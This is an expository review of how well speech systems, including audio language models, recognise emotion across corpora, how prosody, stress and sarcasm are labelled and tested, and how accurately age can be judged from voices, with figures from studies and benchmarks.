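The broadest recent comparison is *VoxEmo*, from March 2026, in which Zhang and colleagues tested two open audio language models, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, on all 35 corpora. They first tested the models without further training, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on each corpus in turn. Fine-tuning changed less than 0.15% of each model's parameters and left its audio encoder unchanged.

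After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio's average macro-F1 was 66.0 out of 100 on acted corpora and 40.1 on natural ones. This gap doesn't isolate the difficulty of natural emotion, because the two groups of corpora also differ in the source of their labels and in their mix of emotions.

Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with EmoBox, a 2024 benchmark of more conventional systems trained separately on each corpus. Without fine-tuning, neither model reached the EmoBox score on any of the 30 corpora that allow a comparison. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio scored higher than EmoBox on 10 corpora and came within three points on another five. It did so on seven of the 11 corpora with at least 5,000 clips, but on none of the nine with fewer than 1,000. On EmoDB, for example, Qwen2-Audio scored 68.0 and EmoBox 92.6.

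Language is another difference that fine-tuning can partly overcome. On Emozionalmente, Qwen2-Audio's best score without fine-tuning was about 22, and fine-tuning on other Italian speakers raised it to 75. The encoder did not change, so it must already have captured much of the emotion in the Italian voices, and the model mainly had to learn to map this to the right labels.

The effect of a prompt depends on the type of corpus. Asking Qwen2-Audio to transcribe the words first lowered its score on CREMA-D from 66 to 20, but helped on six of the seven natural corpora. Actors in CREMA-D speak the same sentences in every emotion, so the transcript doesn't indicate which emotion is being expressed, whereas podcast speakers often say something that fits their mood.

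### Moving Qwen2-Audio between English corpora

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on one of four English corpora and tested it on all four. The table gives Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1.

| Fine-tuned on | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1 | 79.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8 | 82.4 | 24.7 | 31.5 |
| MELD | 86.6 | 81.6 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 29.2 |

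The model fine-tuned on CREMA-D drops from 91.1 on that corpus to 25.8 on podcasts, mostly because the podcast test is harder for every version of the model. Even the model fine-tuned on podcasts reaches only 29.2 on that test. The effect of training on the wrong corpus is the difference between the two models' scores on the same test, which here is 3.4 points.

Oddly, in the podcast column, models fine-tuned on IEMOCAP or MELD score higher than the one fine-tuned on podcasts. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, and these may have suited the podcasts badly. If so, podcast training can achieve a score above 29.2, and the loss from training on CREMA-D instead is greater than 3.4 points.

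An audio language model can partly avoid the problem of missing categories, because the tester names the permitted answers in the request. The model fine-tuned on IEMOCAP's four emotions can still answer "disgust". But it did worse on MELD than it had before fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues point out that IEMOCAP lacks three of MELD's emotions. The missing emotions can't be the whole explanation, because IEMOCAP also lacks four of the podcasts' emotions, and the same fine-tuning improved the podcast score.

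When fine-tuned on one corpus and tested on another, Qwen2-Audio beat its score without fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases. Audio Flamingo 3 did so in only three, and fine-tuning it on podcasts lowered its CREMA-D score by 23 points. The two models have the same encoder and are about the same size, yet their results differed, so successful transfer in one model is weak evidence that another will transfer well. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these scores are a poor guide to how well they would do.

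### Can an untuned model predict the votes?

For the five corpora with individual votes, Zhang and colleagues also measured how close the models came to the soft labels without fine-tuning. They asked the models for a probability for each emotion, using five differently worded requests. They also combined the five single answers as if they were votes, and split any unusable reply's vote equally among the categories. With four categories, three answers of "anger", one of "neutral" and one unusable reply give anger a probability of (3 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.65.

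The table gives Qwen2-Audio's distance from listeners' votes on CREMA-D and on the main podcast test set. Lower is better.

| Request | CREMA-D, KL | CREMA-D, Jensen-Shannon | Podcasts, KL | Podcasts, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 4.11 | 0.196 | 10.37 | 0.421 |
| Describe the voice first | 1.09 | 0.253 | 1.74 | 0.361 |
| Five requests combined | 5.48 | 0.175 | 9.96 | 0.346 |

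The middle row gives reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that such models capture the ambiguity of emotion well. In that row, Qwen2-Audio was asked to describe the voice first, and on average 93% of its replies were unusable. The scoring program replaced each of these with equal probabilities for all emotions, so the row comes close to showing how a program would score without using the audio. It has by far the best KL divergence on both corpora, because the other methods often give almost no probability to an emotion that some listeners chose. On the podcasts it also beats the direct question on Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the combined requests are only slightly better than it.

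The evidence is stronger for CREMA-D, where the combined requests clearly beat equal probabilities on Jensen-Shannon divergence. Comparing untuned models with classifiers trained on soft labels, using the same distances, would show whether the untuned models have any advantage.

### New speakers and a new mix in the Interspeech challenge

A competition can hold constant most of what differs between corpora. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) drew its training and test clips from MSP-Podcast, with different speakers in each. The questionnaire and the kind of recording stayed the same, but the mix of emotions changed sharply. Of the training clips with one of the eight labels, 45% were neutral, while the test set had 400 clips of each emotion.

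*Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that finished among the top three teams, with a macro-F1 just above 0.41. The task drew 166 submissions, and the organisers' baseline scored 0.33. As the worked example shows, a perfect recogniser of only four emotions could have scored about the same as this entry. To prepare for the balanced test, the team joined clips of common emotions to clips of rare ones and averaged their soft labels. On the development clips, this raised average precision for the rare emotions from 0.301 to 0.336, but macro-F1 only from 0.401 to 0.404.

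In *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*, Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues describe the winning entry for arousal, valence and dominance. It reached an average concordance correlation of 0.608, compared with a baseline of 0.580. One of the team's simpler systems scored 0.659 on the development clips but only 0.568 on the test. Its training data already had equal numbers of clips for each emotion, so the new mix of emotions can't be the only reason for the drop. Part of the drop may come from choosing the version that did best on the development clips.

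### Speakers hidden by one overall score

A system can do equally well on two corpora and still fail many of the people in them. Mitra and colleagues' Whisper system, trained on podcasts, had a recall of 0.68 on other podcast clips, 0.68 on the public corpus CMU-MOSEI and 0.65 on Apple's own recordings of conversations. But when the team calculated recall separately for each speaker, only about 5% of podcast speakers and 12% of the speakers in Apple's recordings had a recall above 0.75. About 40% in each of these two corpora had a recall above 0.50.

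Higher average recall did not always mean that a system worked well for more people. On podcasts, a system built on the encoder WavLM had an overall recall of 0.69, compared with 0.67 for one built on HuBERT, but recall was above 0.75 for 3.1% of speakers with both systems.

However, recall for a single speaker is a rough measure. If somebody contributes 20 neutral clips and one surprised clip, a system that recognises all the neutral clips but misses the surprised one has a recall of 50%, averaged across the two emotions. Many low scores may reflect one or two rare clips. Mitra and colleagues blame disagreement about the labels and the large share of neutral speech.

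In Apple's recordings, recall was above 0.75 for about 14% of men and 7% of women. Only about ten of the corpus's 85 speakers passed that threshold, so a few people could have produced the gap. The gap is still worth checking on a larger corpus, because an overall score doesn't show whether a system works less well for women.

### How a score within one corpus becomes too high

Scores sometimes fall on a different corpus because the original score was inflated. The most familiar cause is that the same speakers appear in the training and test data. A system can then learn how a particular person sounds when angry, which doesn't help it recognise anger in speakers it hasn't heard. Schuller and colleagues complained in 2015 that most published tests still allowed this.

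EmoBox and *VoxEmo* keep training and test speakers separate where they can. If a dataset has more than six speakers, they usually divide them into four groups and test on each group in turn. With four to six speakers, they leave out one at a time. With fewer than four, they split the clips at random, so the same voices appear in training and test. TESS is split this way because its 2,800 clips come from only two speakers. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2-Audio's score on TESS from 74 to 99.9. On SAVEE, which has four speakers and also covers seven emotions in English, it raised the score only from 59 to 62. Familiar voices probably explain part of the difference, but SAVEE also provides less training data, with just 480 clips in total.

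A system tested on new speakers may still have been trained on the same script. IEMOCAP's five pairs of actors performed the same plays, so a system tested on one pair may have learned from the others which emotion goes with each line. If every actor shouts the same furious line, the system can label it as anger from the words alone. Testers can avoid this by keeping whole scenes, as well as the test speakers, out of the training data. Fixed sentences are safer if actors speak each one in every emotion, as in CREMA-D.

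Test clips can also be part of a large model's training data. Audio Flamingo 3's published training data include IEMOCAP and MELD, so its scores on them are not evidence of how it handles new recordings. Qwen2-Audio's training data are undisclosed, but some of its scores suggest that they may include CREMA-D and RAVDESS. Without fine-tuning, it identified the intended emotion in 65% of CREMA-D's clips, while human listeners managed 41% from sound alone. It also scored 68 on RAVDESS but only 13 on MEAD, though both are English acted corpora with eight emotions. Differences in recording, acting style or category names could also explain some of that gap, and the cause can't be determined without the training data.

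### What has improved transfer

Better encoders have brought the largest measured gains. On Apple's conversations, Mitra and colleagues' system had a recall of 0.34 with older measurements and 0.65 with Whisper. On CMU-MOSEI the gain was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.68.

In Schuller and colleagues' older experiment, adjusting for each speaker helped most. They subtracted a speaker's average from each measurement and divided by that speaker's standard deviation, so that the system would not classify a naturally loud voice as angry. With this adjustment, recall fell short of the best result by almost two thirds less than it did with no adjustment. The method needs no emotion labels, but it needs several recordings of the same person, which a company won't have for a first-time caller.

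Balancing the training data across emotions helps if the target data is balanced too. Lertpetchpun and colleagues used equal numbers of clips for each emotion and raised their average score on the development clips from 0.600 to 0.659, with nearly all the gain in valence. But the SpEmoC results show that balanced training is risky when most of the target speech is neutral, as on an ordinary telephone line. The developer should estimate how common each emotion is in the company's calls before choosing a training mix.

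Whether a system should use the words depends on the kind of speech. On podcasts, adding a transcript raised the macro-F1 of Feng and colleagues' Whisper system from 0.383 to 0.402. But *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (2025) found that the features that transferred best among five acted corpora came from TRILLsson, an encoder that was built for paralinguistic tasks and is largely insensitive to the words. The difference makes sense because words are informative in a podcast but not when actors repeat fixed sentences.

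The evidence for other remedies is thinner. *Emotion-Disentangled Embedding Alignment for Noise-Robust and Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that a new way of representing clips improved F1 on an unseen corpus by 8.5% for arousal and 6.1% for valence. When Chou trained classifiers on podcasts and tested them on MSP-Improv, keeping every clip and vote in training worked best on four of five versions of the test. Combining corpora is another common suggestion. In *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), adding CREMA-D to IEMOCAP's training data reduced the variation in accuracy between groups of test speakers by 32%. All those speakers came from IEMOCAP, so the result does not show better transfer to a new corpus.

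A developer can also train the system further on a few labelled clips from the setting where it will be used. *M4SER*'s system was trained on MELD, then on a small number of IEMOCAP clips, and reached 75.9% recall on IEMOCAP's four emotions. The telephone company could do the same with its own calls, if it asks listeners to label them by sound alone and reserves some callers' recordings for the test.

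## How are stress, intonation and sarcasm labelled?

Besides sounding happy or angry, the company's callers stress some words, let their pitch rise or fall at the end of a phrase, and sometimes mean the opposite of what they say. A corpus builder can label these features at any of three layers. The first is the sound's pitch, loudness and duration, which an instrument measures. The second is the pattern a listener hears in the sound, such as a stressed word or a rising tone. The third is the pattern's function in the conversation, such as asking a question, drawing a contrast or turning a compliment into sarcasm.

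Moving the stress in "I told you it was Thursday" changes its function, although the words stay the same.

| Stressed word | What the caller may be implying |
|---|---|
| I | You heard it from me, not from my husband |
| told | You have no excuse for not knowing |
| you | I didn't tell your colleague |
| was | It has since changed |
| Thursday | Not Tuesday |

One pattern can also have several functions. An employee who says only "Thursday", with a rising tone, may be asking which day the caller means, expressing disbelief, starting a list of days or checking that the caller is following. Kurumada and Roettger describe the link between sound and meaning as probabilistic, because one sound can support several meanings and speakers can express the same meaning with different sounds. So even if the rise is labelled correctly, we can't tell from that label alone whether the employee asked a question.

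### Agreement among trained transcribers

The standard way to write down stress and intonation patterns is ToBI (Tones and Break Indices). Researchers developed it for American English between 1991 and 1994, and others soon adapted it to Glasgow English, German and Japanese (Beckman, Hirschberg and Shattuck-Hufnagel, *The original ToBI system and the evolution of the ToBI framework*). A transcriber listens to a recording while looking at a graph of its pitch, and adds two main rows of labels.

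One row is for tones. An asterisk marks a pitch accent, the tone on a syllable that stands out. H\* is high, L\* is low, and L+H\* is a rise from low to high. Other symbols describe the end of a phrase, such as L-L% for a fall and H-H% for a high rise. The other row grades the break between each pair of words from 0 to 4. A 0 means the words run together, as when "did you" becomes "didja". A 1 is an ordinary word boundary, and 3 and 4 usually mark the ends of smaller and larger phrases. The employee's rising "Thursday" might be labelled L\* H-H% whether she is asking a question or expressing disbelief.

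Pitrelli, Beckman and Hirschberg (1994), in *Evaluation of prosodic transcription labeling reliability in the tobi framework*, compared transcribers ranging from experts to beginners. Pairs of transcribers agreed 88% of the time on whether a kind of tone was present and 81% on its exact label. Their break numbers were within one step of each other in 92% of cases. These figures include agreement by chance and seem to combine accents with the tones at the ends of phrases. For accents alone, Breen, Dilley and colleagues (2012), in *Inter-transcriber reliability for two systems of prosodic annotation*, quote lower figures from the same experiment, 81% for presence and 64% for type.

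Breen and colleagues ran a larger test that corrected for chance. Four students who had never labelled prosody learned ToBI and transcribed about 36 minutes of radio news and telephone conversation. Four experts, two from the student group and two of the study's authors, then transcribed another six minutes. The table gives their kappas.

| Distinction | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accent or no accent | 0.71 | 0.74 |
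| High accent, low accent or none | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Exact type of accent, or none | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Phrase boundary or no boundary | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Large boundary, small boundary or none | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Breen and colleagues count labels as reliable when agreement between transcribers has a kappa above 0.60. By that standard, even newly trained transcribers can reliably label where a pitch accent falls and whether it is high or low, and experienced ones can also reliably label phrase boundaries. Both groups' labels for the exact type of pitch accent are doubtful.

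The main difficulty is telling H\* from L+H\*. When at least one of two transcribers chose L+H\*, both chose it in only 16% of cases for the students and 40% for the experts, as calculated from the published counts. In most of the other cases, the second label was H\*. This matters because linguists often associate L+H\* with contrast, so a researcher might use it to find sentences in which a caller means "Thursday, not Tuesday".

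In Turnbull, Royer and colleagues' *Prominence perception in and out of context*, untrained listeners heard words with an L+H\* accent as more prominent, on average, than words with an H\* accent. That may be a difference of degree, but transcribers using ToBI must choose one label or the other.

More recently, *Syntactic and Prosodic Phrasal Alignment in Naturalistic Language* has criticised hand labelling as slow, subjective and not very reliable. It is slow, since the students needed weeks of training before they could start. The criticism about reliability holds for identifying the exact type of accent, but not for detecting whether an accent is present.

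### Agreement among untrained listeners

Annotators need no training for rapid prosody transcription, a method the linguist Jennifer Cole and her colleagues have used widely. They listen to a recording in real time and mark on a printed transcript which words stand out and where each group of words ends. Each word's score is the share of annotators who marked it, much like a soft label for emotion.

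In Mo, Cole and Lee's *Naïve listeners' prominence and boundary perception* (2008), more than 70 people marked prominence and boundaries in spontaneous American speech. They agreed more about boundaries than about prominence, with a Fleiss' kappa of up to about 0.62 for boundaries. Pauses probably make boundaries easier to hear. *The Prosodic Characteristics of Non-referential Co-speech Gestures* reports a small preliminary test in which eight untrained listeners marked more and stronger boundaries where the silence between two words was longer.

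Prominence has no such obvious cue. For *Knowing What to Stress* (2026), three fluent English speakers marked every word they heard as stressed in 50 synthetic utterances, and their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.36. The trained transcribers' 0.71 is not directly comparable, because they judged syllables in natural speech and could see the pitch. Agreement may also depend on the language. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words as well as marking emphasis. *Rapid Prosody Transcription as a tool* reports that 65 people who listened to Mandarin TED talks agreed less about prominence than people in earlier studies.

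The instructions listeners get also affect which words they mark. In *Listening for sound, listening for meaning*, some participants were told to attend to how words sounded and others to what they meant. The two groups often marked different words as prominent, but placed boundaries after largely the same words. People given general instructions answered much like those who attended to sound, so a researcher who wants to know which word matters most to the speaker's message must ask for that explicitly. Turnbull and colleagues similarly found that a contrast between two phrases affected people's marks only when the instructions drew attention to the discourse.

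Cole, Mahrt and Roy (2017), in *Crowd-sourcing prosodic annotation*, found online workers about as reliable as people in a laboratory. People familiar with the speakers' dialect were more reliable. The same features of sound and context predicted the marks of both experts and non-experts. Cole and colleagues recommend groups of 10 to 12, which is enough for an average over many words but gives only a rough estimate for a single word. If half of all listeners would mark a word as prominent, the share in a group of 12 will typically be off by about 14 percentage points.

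### Labels that software measures or sets

Software can label how prominent each word sounds without human judgements. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) uses a collection of English audiobooks in which a program gave every word a prominence score. The program combines pitch, energy and duration into one signal and analyses how it rises and falls. Words scoring below 0.4 count as non-prominent, those from 0.4 to 1.2 as prominent, and those above 1.2 as very prominent.

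When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reran the procedure, 91.4% of the labels were the same. The rest changed because of updates to the program and small differences in where the software placed the start and end of each word. When two people read the same text aloud, their words had the same label only 63.8% of the time, so the text alone does not determine a single correct stress pattern.

The best speech classifier matched 84.7% of the labels, a good score for predicting the program's output, but no listener had confirmed those labels. Words that score 1.19 and 1.21 get different labels, although people would probably hear no difference in emphasis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge this by defining prominence as "what the labels measure".

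Researchers can also synthesise speech and label each clip with the setting that produced it. For *WavBench*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) synthesised clips with low, normal or high pitch and volume, and slow, normal or fast speech. Ten annotators then checked the clips for naturalness and accuracy. The table shows how often five audio language models identified the setting.

| Setting | Lowest score | Highest score |
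|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 23% | 34% |
| Volume | 31% | 51% |
| Speed | 44% | 55% |

The three answers were equally common, so guessing would score 33%, which means none of the models showed any real ability to identify pitch. The models included GPT-4o Audio and Qwen3-Omni, both much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The task may also be harder than it looks, because a voice is high or low compared with something, usually the speaker's normal voice, which a listener who hears one clip of a stranger doesn't know. Testing people on the same clips would show how much of the failure is due to the models.

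A designer can alter a recording by a known amount and have the system compare the two versions. Raising a 200-hertz voice by three semitones brings it to about 238 hertz, so the label "higher" is certain. It would be just as certain if the designer raised the voice by a hundredth of a semitone, which hardly anyone would notice. The designer can check whether people notice a change by playing them both versions in random order and asking which is higher. If they are right only half the time, they are guessing. A system that succeeds where they fail is good at measuring pitch, but its success doesn't show that its judgements match what a caller's listeners hear.

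### Tests of what stress implies

The function of stress is harder to label. For *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025), annotators wrote sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. At least one other annotator checked each sentence, and a professional actor then recorded the versions. In one task, a model receives the recording and its transcript and identifies the stressed words. In the other, it receives the recording and chooses between two meanings. For "I didn't take your book", stress on "your" implies that the speaker took someone else's, while stress on "book" implies that the speaker took something else. Because both meanings fit the words, a model that uses only the words should score about 50% on this second task.

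StressTest uses intended labels, meaning that the correct answer is what the actor meant to convey. Yosha and colleagues checked these labels by having three people judge each of 100 recordings. Individuals chose the intended meaning 92.6% of the time, and the majority did so for 96% of recordings, which shows that listeners can hear what the labels describe.

A companion test, StressPresso, uses existing recordings of four speakers. Annotators listened to the stress and worked out what the speaker might have meant, so the test's answers are interpretations that the speakers may not have intended. The table shows how often people and models chose the correct meaning in each test.

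| | StressTest | StressPresso |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| StresSLM, trained for the task | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, given the words and the correct stress as text | 86.2% | 83.6% |
| Stress detector followed by GPT-4o | 83.4% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.2% | 51.4% |

The third row separates errors in hearing stress from errors in interpreting it. Even when GPT-4o was told exactly which words were stressed, it chose the wrong meaning for about 14% of StressTest's recordings. GPT-4o Audio, which had to detect the stress from the audio, scored 17 points lower. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

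A model can also choose the right meaning without locating the stress precisely. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to name the stressed words, it found 75% of them, but only 36% of the words it named were stressed. Yosha and colleagues suggest that having two possible meanings to choose from helped it identify which word's stress mattered.

StresSLM is Qwen2-Audio fine-tuned on about 17,000 synthetic clips. Yosha and colleagues put asterisks around the words the synthesiser should stress, but it often stressed the wrong word or none. They checked the clips with a separate stress detector, and only about 4,500 passed.

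Context can make the right stress clearer. In *Knowing What to Stress*, three people read 50 sentences, each with a context that required a contrast, and picked the word a speaker should stress. At least two of them chose the same word for 94% of the sentences, and that word nearly always matched the test's answer. The few exceptions had more than one plausible word to stress. The benchmark uses these answers to test whether a synthesiser stresses the word that the context requires.

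EmphAssess, which de Seyssel and Dhekane describe alongside StressTest, tests whether a system keeps the emphasis when it turns speech into other speech, for example by translating it. If an English speaker stresses "your" in "I didn't take your book", the Spanish version should stress the word for "your". The tester has to find the emphasised words in both recordings and match them across the languages, so a mistake in either step can look like a mistake in the translation. A system can pass by keeping the emphasis without understanding that it implies the speaker took someone else's book.

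### Sarcasm needs the conversation

Two words with the same stress can have similar acoustic measurements, but no acoustic measurement is specific to sarcasm. Suppose the tired employee says "How lovely to hear from you" in a high pitch, with a long, heavily stressed "lovely". This is a warm welcome if the customer has just sent the staff flowers. It is probably sarcastic if the customer is calling to complain for the fifth time that day, yet the two recordings could be identical.

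Labellers who hear only a clip of an employee talking to a customer can judge whether she sounds sarcastic, but not whether she means to be. To judge her intent, they need at least the preceding turns, and should preferably know how the two people get on. Her own account is the most direct evidence of what she meant, although she might not admit to mocking the customer.

Labellers can also identify sarcasm from context without hearing the voice. If a caller says "I've been on hold for an hour" and the employee replies "How lovely", a labeller could call the reply sarcastic from the transcript alone. A corpus builder can separate the effects of context and voice by collecting votes from people who read the conversation, people who hear only the clip of the reply, and people who hear the whole exchange. Suppose two out of five people hear sarcasm in the clip alone, but all five do once they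 hear the caller's complaint. A system that receives only the clip should then predict the two-to-three split, and it should not be marked wrong for failing to answer "sarcastic", because its input did not include the complaint.

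## How accurately can age be judged from a voice?

Unlike sarcasm, a speaker's age does not depend on the conversation, and a birth certificate can confirm it. But an age label can record either birth-date age, which is the time since the speaker was born, or perceived age, which is how old the speaker sounds to listeners. A woman of 60 who sounds 45 to nearly everyone has a birth-date age of 60 and a perceived age of 45.

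The right label depends on the use. A chatbot with safeguards for children needs birth-date age, because the laws behind those safeguards protect people under 13 or under 18. A detective using a recorded threat to narrow down suspects also needs birth-date age, although a witness who heard the caller can offer only a perceived age. A casting director searching an archive for an elderly narrator needs perceived age, and may accept a 50-year-old who sounds elderly. Speakers can also try to change how old they sound. In *Vocal Age Disguise*, people who did so changed their pitch and speech rate.

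### What changes in a voice with age

Pitch drops at puberty and then changes slowly, in different ways for women and men. In *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*, Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues (2023) measured the voices of 12,901 Icelanders aged 18 to 93. Women's pitch when reading aloud fell by about 0.8 hertz per year of age, from 223 hertz in their twenties to 197 at 60, and then levelled off. Men's pitch stayed at 124 hertz until about 60 and then rose by about 0.6 hertz per year of age.

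People of the same age differ by about as much. In the Swedish recordings used in *Can you hear my age?* (Skoog Waller, Eriksson and Sörqvist, 2015), the standard deviation of women's pitch within an age group was 22 to 29 hertz. A woman of 30 with a naturally low voice can therefore have the pitch of a typical 60-year-old. Speaking rate and loudness also help, because older people tend to speak more slowly, and the loudness of their voices varies more from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next.

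Smoking also affects pitch. Byeon and Cha (2020), in *Evaluating the effects of smoking on the voice and subjective voice problems*, pooled nine studies and found that smokers' pitch was 0.4 standard deviations lower. If the standard deviation is 25 hertz, that is 10 hertz, or roughly how much a woman's voice drops over 12 years of ageing. Illness makes age even harder to judge. *Many Changes in Speech through Aging* attributes many of the differences in older people's speech to cognitive decline, so a healthy 80-year-old might sound younger than an ill 70-year-old. *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a review of the ageing larynx, reports that acoustic findings also vary with sex, speaking task and recording conditions.

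### How well people judge age

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates miss:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|x_i-y_i|$$

Here *x* is the estimated age, *y* the true age and *N* the number of estimates. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel, so an estimate 2 years too high and another 8 years too low give an error of 5 years.

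Skoog Waller and colleagues played the voices of 36 Swedes to students, who estimated each speaker's age. One group of 81 students heard the speakers read a text, and another 86 heard them describe a route on a map in their own words. The table shows the mean absolute error in years.

| Age of speakers | Reading aloud | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| 40 to 50 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| 60 to 70 | 14.5 | 11.1 |

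The students' guesses were off by an average of about 11 years for read speech and 9 for spontaneous speech. Always guessing 45 would have been off by about 14 years on average, if the ages were spread evenly within each group. So the students did get some information about age from the voices, but less than people might expect given how easily they form such impressions.

The student listeners overestimated the ages of young speakers and underestimated those of old ones. Skoog Waller and colleagues suggest that when a voice gives few clues, guessing near the middle of the possible range keeps the error small. The students were mostly in their twenties, so they may also have been more familiar with how people their own age talk. An experiment with older listeners could test that.

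The researchers also sped up some clips by 10% and slowed others by 10%, without changing the pitch. Older speakers sounded younger when sped up and older when slowed down. The effect was weaker for young speakers. A detective should therefore expect witnesses to underestimate the age of an older caller who spoke in a hurry.

Even very short sounds carry some information about age. In *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types* (Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues, 2023), 405 listeners judged the ages of speakers from a pool of 208, aged 18 to 67. Their guesses correlated with the speakers' real ages even when they heard only a single vowel, and the correlation was stronger for longer speech. But guesses can correlate with real ages and still be far from them, because a listener who guesses 15 years too low for everybody still puts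 the speakers in the right order.

### How trustworthy the recorded ages are

Alharthi, Zamani and colleagues (2025), in *Tessellated Linear Model for Age Prediction from Voice*, point out that an exact label requires the speaker's age at the time of recording, and that most corpora with age labels contain only guesses. Contributors to Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of donated recordings, give their age by decade. If a developer converts "thirties" to 35, a system that predicted every speaker's exact age would still have a mean absolute error of about 2.5 years when measured against those labels.

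Researchers can work out a famous speaker's age by looking up their birth year and subtracting it from the year of the recording. *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition* (2021) describes doing this for celebrity interviews on YouTube. Three databases gave consistent birth years for only 5,157 speakers. YouTube supplies the date of upload, not of recording, so a 1995 interview uploaded in 2015 would make the speaker's calculated age 20 years too high. To avoid this, the researchers generally kept a video only if its title and description both mentioned the upload year, although they accepted the title alone for training data. This left 2,817 speakers with age labels.

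*VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) follows 293 people through up to 17 years of online videos. Their ages weren't known, so an age-estimation model assigned each person to an age group. Software trained to predict those groups would learn the model's mistakes. The time between two videos of the same person is much more certain, so the corpus is better suited to studying how a voice changes over time than to testing how accurately age can be judged from it.

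### Software compared with a constant guess

A small error in estimating age may only mean that the speakers are of similar ages, so always guessing the same age is a useful baseline. Alharthi and colleagues used TIMIT, a corpus of read American English whose speakers are mostly young adults. Their system sorts voices into regions and fits a separate formula for age in each. Its mean absolute error was 3.97 years, the lowest on that corpus at the time. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 5.55 years, so the system removed only about 28% of the error. Always guessing the median age would be an even stronger baseline, because no other constant guess has a lower mean absolute error.

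*VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison across corpora. The VoxKnesset corpus contains about 2,300 hours of speech by 393 members of Israel's parliament, with birth years from official records. The paper compares it with TIMIT, AgeVoxCeleb (celebrity speech) and HPP-Voice (a large Hebrew corpus from a health study). For each corpus, the researchers passed ten-second clips through a speech encoder and fitted a simple regression to predict age from its output. No speaker appeared in both training and test data.

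They also report *R*², which compares squared errors with those from always guessing the test speakers' average age. It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates only as good as that guess, and negative for worse ones. The table shows results for three corpora, first with training on the same corpus and then with training on the other three. With same-corpus training, the error on HPP-Voice was between those on TIMIT and AgeVoxCeleb.

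| Test corpus | Same corpus: error in years | Same corpus: *R*² | Other corpora: error in years | Other corpora: *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 4.6 | 0.43 | 14.2 | −2.52 |
| VoxKnesset | 6.3 | 0.42 | 7.6 | 0.33 |
| AgeVoxCeleb | 7.3 | 0.57 | 10.2 | 0.17 |

When models are trained and tested on the same corpus, the error is largest on AgeVoxCeleb, at 7.3 years, but *R*² is also highest there. Its speakers range from 5 to 95 years old, so guessing the same age for everyone would produce a much larger error than on TIMIT. Some of the error may also come from the labels, which Marmor and colleagues describe in one place as estimated.

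Marmor and colleagues conclude that the age signal transfers across languages and corpora. The result on VoxKnesset supports this best, but the training data for that test included HPP-Voice, which is also in Hebrew and has by far the most speakers. On TIMIT, the transferred system did much worse than guessing the same age for every speaker. It was trained mostly on older people and other kinds of recording, which probably made its estimates for young Americans far too high.

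### Why estimates drift towards the middle

Software trained to minimise its average error learns to do what the Swedish students did. When the voice leaves much uncertain, the safest estimate lies between what the voice suggests and the average age in the training data. For a well-fitted regression tested on similar people, the average estimate for speakers of a given age is about

$$\text{average age} + R^2 \times (\text{true age} - \text{average age})$$

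If the average age is 55 and *R*² is 0.42, a 75-year-old will get an estimate of about 63 on average, and a 35-year-old about 47. This compression keeps the overall error low, but it's a problem for anyone interested in the very young or the very old.

The regression was also poor at detecting that a particular person had aged. Marmor and colleagues applied it to recordings of the same politicians made many years apart, and the predicted difference levelled off at one to two years. The regression seems to have relied on stable differences between people, perhaps including generational habits of speech. A network trained on pairs of recordings did better with two of three encoders, estimating gaps of about 8.5 and 10 years when the true gap was 14. However, the parliament's recording equipment probably changed over the same period, and the network could have detected that change.

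### From an average error to an age check

A mean absolute error of 5 years is large for an age check. If the errors are normally distributed and equally likely to be too high or too low, their standard deviation is the mean absolute error multiplied by √(π/2), or about 6.3 years. A 16-year-old would then pass as 18 whenever the error is at least +2 years (0.32 standard deviations), which happens about 37% of the time.

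A service can add a safety margin by requiring an estimated age of at least 25, a rule known as Challenge 25. The table shows how many people would pass each check.

| True age | Pass if estimate is 18 or over | Pass if estimate is 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 3% |
| 16 | 37% | 8% |
| 20 | 63% | 21% |
| 30 | 97% | 79% |

The margin stops most of the 16-year-olds, but also four out of five 20-year-olds, who would need to prove their age another way. Estimates from faces can be more precise. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports a mean error of 3.08 years in tests by the US standards institute NIST. Under the same assumptions, 30% of 16-year-olds would pass as 18 and 1% as 25.

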